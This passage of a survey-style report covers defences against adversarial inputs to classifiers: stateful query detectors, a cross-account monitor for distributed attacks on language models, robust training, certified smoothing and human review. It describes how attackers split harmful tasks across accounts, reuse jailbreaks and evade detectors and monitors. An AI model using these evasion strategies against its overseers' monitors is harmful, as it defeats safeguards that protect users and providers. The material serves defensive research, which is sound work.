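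Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) prove upper bounds on the detection rates of a broad class of stateful detectors and describe a basic trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. Designers have usually chosen the encoding and threshold by trial and error.

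Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, also use the model's answers. Their method first collects at least 15 similar queries, using a loose threshold that lets in many false alarms. It then examines the "soft labels", the probabilities the model gives to each class. In a search for an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the probability of the original class tends to drift as the attacker makes progress. For similar but harmless pictures, Lee and colleagues expect this probability to vary over time without a pattern.

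They check for a pattern with the Ljung–Box test, which computes

*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) Σ *r*ₖ² / (*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from 1 to *h*,

where *n* is the number of queries, *r*ₖ is the correlation between probabilities *k* queries apart, and *h* is the longest gap considered. If the probabilities were unrelated over time, a large *Q* would be unlikely. The detector raises an alarm when the chance of a value at least this large is below 2.5%.

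The table shows how many of the 100 sequences of each type each detector flagged. Each sequence had 50 queries. The first number in each cell is for CIFAR-10 and the second is for ImageNet.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | Two-phase method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated images | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
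| Noisy copies of one image | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Tuning removed Blacklight's false alarms, but it then missed about half of the attacks. The two-phase method avoided this trade-off in the test.

In a harder test, with attack queries mixed into a longer stream, the method flagged 98–100% of the attack queries. Lee and colleagues report average "false positive rates" of 0% for CIFAR-10 and 6% for ImageNet, but they define this rate as the share of flagged queries that were harmless. The stream contained at least seven harmless queries for every attack query, so the method flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless ones on average. We can't compare this rate directly with the 0.04% for query provenance analysis.

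The method may do worse on other cameras. If it gets dark slowly or a car approaches, a model's probabilities could drift without any attack. The detector also has nothing to test if the attacker sends fewer than 15 similar queries.

### Language-model requests from several accounts

People who misuse language models can divide a task among several accounts, so that no single conversation looks clearly harmful. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for related requests across accounts. It works as follows:

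1. An ordinary monitor reads each request with its own conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the request and its context into a list of numbers that reflects their meaning.
3. The system compares these numbers with the centres of existing clusters. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.
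5. If the new request is suspicious enough, or several moderately suspicious ones have accumulated in its cluster, a language model reads the evidence together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The monitor added negligible delay to about 99% of requests, because the slower reading in the last step is rare.

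Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on cyberattack exercises hidden in harmless conversations, mostly about programming. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the campaign's harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
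| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The improvement is useful but modest. Brown and colleagues used 50 attack tasks, so the difference in the last two rows is about five campaigns, although they repeated the test with five samples of harmless traffic. They also report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and a big provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

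Refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations would be a problem for a real service. With 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, that rate means refusing 400 harmless ones, more than the total number of harmful ones. Anthropic's most recent classifiers against jailbreaks refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because Brown and colleagues deliberately used a strict policy that forbids even practice exercises in hacking. A provider could also respond to the alarm with a human review instead of a refusal.

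Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, using 1,159 user IDs. Brown and colleagues were surprised that the monitor also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same attack across accounts. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first and then levelled off.

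This suggests that monitoring across accounts is most useful against someone who is still developing a universal jailbreak or using one repeatedly. Someone who already has a working jailbreak and needs one answer may leave only one conversation to examine. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that determined attackers can still hide their tasks and complete parts of them.

### Privacy

Stateful detection requires a record of what users have sent. Chen and colleagues warn that keeping queries longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, and their detector stores short codes instead of whole pictures. Blacklight stores hashes, which are difficult to turn back into pictures, and can delete them every day or two. But the provider can still use the hashes to tell that two users sent nearly the same photograph, which the users might want to keep private.

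The language-model monitor is more intrusive. It keeps excerpts from suspicious conversations, and another model processes excerpts from different users together. A harmless user could have a request refused partly because of what other users wrote. The provider could limit this by deleting the excerpts sooner, but an attacker could then evade the monitor more easily by spreading requests over a longer period.

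## Protecting individual inputs when the traffic looks normal

Suppose a fraudster uses a private copy of a company's filter to prepare one forged invoice, then sends it once. The traffic statistics don't change, and the company has no earlier queries to compare it with. The company can still examine the invoice itself, use a classifier that is harder to fool, or add a check before anyone pays.

### Detectors that judge one input at a time

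A per-input detector accepts or rejects each input independently of the others. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes several kinds. Some are separate classifiers trained on examples of attacks. Others run statistical tests, or alter the input slightly and check whether the original classifier's output changes.

Early detectors did badly against attackers who knew about them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than researchers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. An attacker who set out to fool both the detector and the classifier could evade all ten. Five added no resistance, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

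In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) gave a general reason to expect such failures. He proved that anyone with a good detector could use it to build a good classifier, although a very slow one. Building a good detector is therefore nearly as hard as building a good classifier, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, without working out the right label.

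Here a detector is a classifier that can also answer "reject". It protects an input up to distance ε if it labels the original correctly and never gives a wrong label to any altered version within ε, though it may reject those. The slow classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the incoming input. If the detector accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of that input for something the detector accepts, and use that label.
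3. If there is nothing, guess.

For example, let ε be 8, and suppose an attacker moves an image a distance of 4. The search in step 2 covers the original image, which the detector accepts, so it always finds an input the detector accepts. That input is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, and within that distance the detector never gives a wrong label. The slow classifier therefore resists every change up to 4. Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier that resists changes up to ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector for changes up to ε.

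The first proof treats each input separately, so it applies to a chosen input as well as to averages over many inputs. A detector that protected one image against perturbations of size up to 8 would yield a classifier that protects that image against perturbations of size up to 4.

The argument has two main assumptions. The first is that the measure of distance obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual limits on pixel changes satisfy this, but the usual measure for stickers and patches doesn't. The second is that the slow classifier has unlimited computing time when it runs, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast detector that beats every fast classifier. Tramèr thinks such a gap is unlikely for a reason that is sensible but not part of the proof. A lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing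 power does, and the slow classifier needs no extra data.

Tramèr used the result to check claims about 14 published detectors. One claimed 75% accuracy against changes up to 2.9, which implies a slow classifier with 75% accuracy against changes up to 1.45. The best existing classifier had 30% accuracy. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed, mostly because the designers hadn't tested against attackers who knew about the detector.

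### A detector trained against informed attackers

More recent work does test against such attackers. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave an ordinary image classifier unchanged and add a second network, the verifier. They generate images that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier, and train the verifier to recover the original labels. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's answer a probability below a threshold, which they set to reject about 5% of harmless images.

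The attacker in the tests knew both networks and tried to make the classifier output a particular wrong label. The table shows the share of successful attacks on the classifier that the verifier caught.

| Dataset | Limit of 8 (out of 255) on each pixel value | Limit of 3.0 on straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 39% | 3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42% | 2% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 47% | 62% |

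Four older types of detector caught less than 3% of attacks under the first limit, so this is a large improvement. The verifier had trained only on attacks under that limit, which partly explains its failures in the second column. The second limit is also looser for small images. A distance of 3.0 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes every value by about 14 out of 255, compared with about 5 for an image of STL-10's standard size.

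Almost all of the improvement comes from training on attacks that target the verifier. Without that training, 99.8% of CIFAR-10 attacks got past the verifier, compared with 54% with it. The verifier is in effect a robust classifier, which fits Tramèr's argument.

The results also pass Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10, the system rejects about 5% of harmless images, misses 61% of attacks and mislabels 7% of ordinary images. Even if these errors never overlap, it handles 27% of images safely at a limit of 8. That implies a slow classifier with 27% accuracy at a limit of 4, well below the roughly 79% that real classifiers had reached by 2021.

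A fraudster with one prepared input would still get past this detector about six times in ten. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, the defender would have a 39% chance of catching it and would reject about 500 harmless inputs. The detector makes more sense for a small number of valuable inputs, where someone can look at every rejection.

### How robust are the best classifiers?

The defender can also make the classifier harder to fool. The main method is adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and trains the network on them with the correct labels. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score when someone finds a stronger attack.

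The table shows leading results. The CIFAR-10 result with a limit of 8 (from April 2026) and the CIFAR-100 result come from RobustBench. The other two come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of the models on the RobustBench leaderboard.

| Benchmark | Limit on the change | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 out of 255 per value | 93.68% | 73.71% |
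| CIFAR-10 | Straight-line distance of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 out of 255 per value | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4 out of 255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Bunzel's two figures may be slightly too high. Both are for models that use the MeanSparse technique, and stronger attacks have lowered the scores of other MeanSparse models by two or three points. On CIFAR-10, one model's score fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, which dropped it from first place. On the other hand, Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lack better recent models. Researchers have also trained larger models, for example in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024), so 62.12% may not be the highest score on ImageNet.

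An attacker who must use one randomly chosen image would succeed about 26% of the time against the best CIFAR-10 model in the first row. That figure includes the roughly 6% of images that the model gets wrong even without an attack. An attacker who can use any image needs only one vulnerable image.

Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Across all 30 robust ImageNet models, the average gap to an ordinary model of the same design is 8.5 points. The top robust model is 12.2 points less accurate than the best model without adversarial training, but that gap overstates the loss because the two models have different designs. For a company that rarely faces attacks, the extra errors on ordinary images could easily outweigh the benefit.

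### A certificate for one input

A robust accuracy of 73.71% doesn't tell the defender whether one particular picture is safe. A certificate does, because it is a proof for a single input that no change up to a certain size alters the label. A common way to compute one for a large network is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For an input *x*, it works as follows:

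1. Make many copies of *x* and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify all the noisy copies and find the most common label.
3. Use the counts to calculate a lower limit *p* on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, with 99.9% confidence, for example.
4. If *p* is above one half, output the label with the radius

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

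where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Otherwise, give no answer.

No change with a straight-line length below *R* can alter the most common label. A linear filter shows why. If its decision boundary is at distance *d* from *x*, a noisy copy stays on the same side as *x* with probability Φ(*d*/σ), so the distance can be calculated from the share *p* of copies that stay, as *d* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*). A neural network's boundary can have any shape, but for a given *p*, no shape lets an attacker alter the most common label with a smaller change than a flat boundary does.

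For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and *p* is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and *R* is 0.58. In a CIFAR-10 picture, this radius covers a change of 2.7 out of 255 to every value, or 148 to a single value. It doesn't cover every change within the leaderboard's limit of 8 per value, which allows a straight-line distance of up to 1.74. If *p* were only 0.8, the radius would fall to 0.21.

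Certifying a large radius takes a lot of computing. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that *p* is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. With 100,000 copies, the radius could reach 0.95. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes defences with guarantees as often impractical for this reason. But a defender doesn't have to certify every input, and a decision about a large payment justifies a few minutes of computing.

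A certificate is most useful when the defender already has the input that the attacker wants to use. Suppose a website wants to block one banned picture. If the smoothed classifier labels it "banned" with a radius of 0.58, every altered copy within that distance also gets that label, whatever method the attacker uses. Average accuracy on banned pictures doesn't guarantee this for a particular picture. An attacker who will accept any banned picture can look for one without a certificate, so the site would have to certify its whole collection.

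The company with the forged invoice never sees the fraudster's original version, but it can compute a radius for the version it receives. If the radius is larger than any change the attacker could have made, the original would have received the same label. If the radius is smaller, the company can have a person review the input. Tramèr points out that this turns a certified classifier into a detector, though the detector will also reject harmless inputs that the method fails to certify.

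A certificate guarantees a stable label, which may still be wrong, so it doesn't help if the classifier already accepts the original forgery. It also doesn't cover larger changes, including most rotations and crops, or an attacker who starts from a different input. The method relies on adding small amounts of noise to numbers, so a text filter would need a different version.

### Protecting against the most expensive errors

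Most robust training treats all errors as equally bad. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Zhang and Evans let the defender set a cost for each pair of classes. A car maker might give a high cost to attacks that turn "stop" into "speed limit" and a low one to the reverse. Training then adds a penalty only where the network lacks a guarantee against a change with a nonzero cost. On small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, this substantially reduced the errors with an assigned cost that an attacker might cause, while ordinary accuracy stayed about the same.

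The defender may give up resistance to less serious errors, because the training does not protect against an error given zero weight. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Error | Cost | Attack success, equal protection | Attack success, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" read as "speed limit" | 100 | 20% | 8% |
| "Speed limit" read as "stop" | 1 | 20% | 45% |

With one attack of each kind, the expected cost falls from 20.2 to 8.45, but the expected number of errors rises from 0.40 to 0.53, so a vandal who wants as many errors as possible does better against the second system. The choice also depends on the defender's cost estimates being right, and the table's figure may be too low for the damage done by a car that stops suddenly on a motorway.

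These costs depend on the labels and not on the individual input, so the method protects all stop signs equally. *The security of machine learning* (2010) models an evasion attack as a game in which the cost can also depend on the input. The difference matters less in a face recognition system where every employee is a separate class, because the defender can set a high cost for misclassifying anyone as an employee with access to the vault.

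### Moving the boundary at random

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues suggested placing the decision boundary partly at random to hamper targeted attacks. Their argument was about attacks on training, in which the attacker has to push the boundary past one particular point. This takes more work if the attacker can't tell exactly where the boundary is. They also listed randomisation as a defence against targeted evasion, but gave no separate argument for it.

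Some of this reasoning also applies to evasion attacks, in which the attacker moves the input instead of the boundary. A random boundary makes the result of any one attempt uncertain. This matters less to an attacker with thousands of messages, because the randomness lets through some messages that would have been blocked as well as blocking some that would have passed.

But a random boundary can also help a targeted attacker. Suppose the spam filter from the worked example adds a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score. The last column assumes that the filter draws a new number each time and that the spammer needs one success.

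| Message | Fixed boundary | Random boundary, one attempt | Random boundary, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three added words (score −0.2) | Passes | 66% | 99.5% |
| Two added words (score 0.2) | Blocked | 34% | 88% |

The message with two added words could never pass the fixed filter, but with a random boundary the spammer can keep sending it until it passes. Randomisation helps the defender only if the attacker gets very few attempts and can't build in a safety margin. A spammer who can add enough words to reach a score of −1.0 passes 98% of the time on the first attempt.

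The defender could instead draw the random number once and keep it secret. Sending the same message again would then get the same result, but a spammer could use probes to find the boundary. The defender could also calculate the number from the message's content with a secret key. Identical copies would get the same answer, but changing one harmless word would give the spammer a new draw.

Randomisation also blocks some legitimate messages. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a legitimate message with a score of −0.5 has a 16% chance of being blocked. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged that randomisation raises the basic error rate, and left the question of how much to use as an open problem. Tramèr later listed randomness among the simple defences known to be ineffective. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of repeated attempts because it takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of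 the input, so its answer rarely changes from one run to the next.

### Checks outside the model

If a single error would be very expensive, it is often safest to have a person check the input too. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a day, of which 40 are for more than $50,000. Someone could check all 40 in a few hours, however the classifier labels them. This check doesn't depend on anyone noticing an attack, so it covers even a perfectly disguised invoice above that amount.

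A person is a useful second judge partly because people and robust classifiers make different mistakes. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to generate the images matched people's answers only about half the time, but this is expected because whenever two classifiers chose opposite labels, only one could match a person's answer. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers, which agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

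People are also easy to fool. More than half of the recipients in Heiding and colleagues' phishing study clicked the link in an email that AI had tailored to them. A good forged invoice looks genuine to an accountant too, so the accountant needs information that the attacker doesn't control. For example, they could compare the invoice with the purchase order, or call the supplier on a number already on file.

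A fraudster who knows about the $50,000 rule may split one large invoice into several small ones. Each then escapes the manual check, but the fraudster has to get more inputs past the filter, and the company has more chances to notice the pattern.
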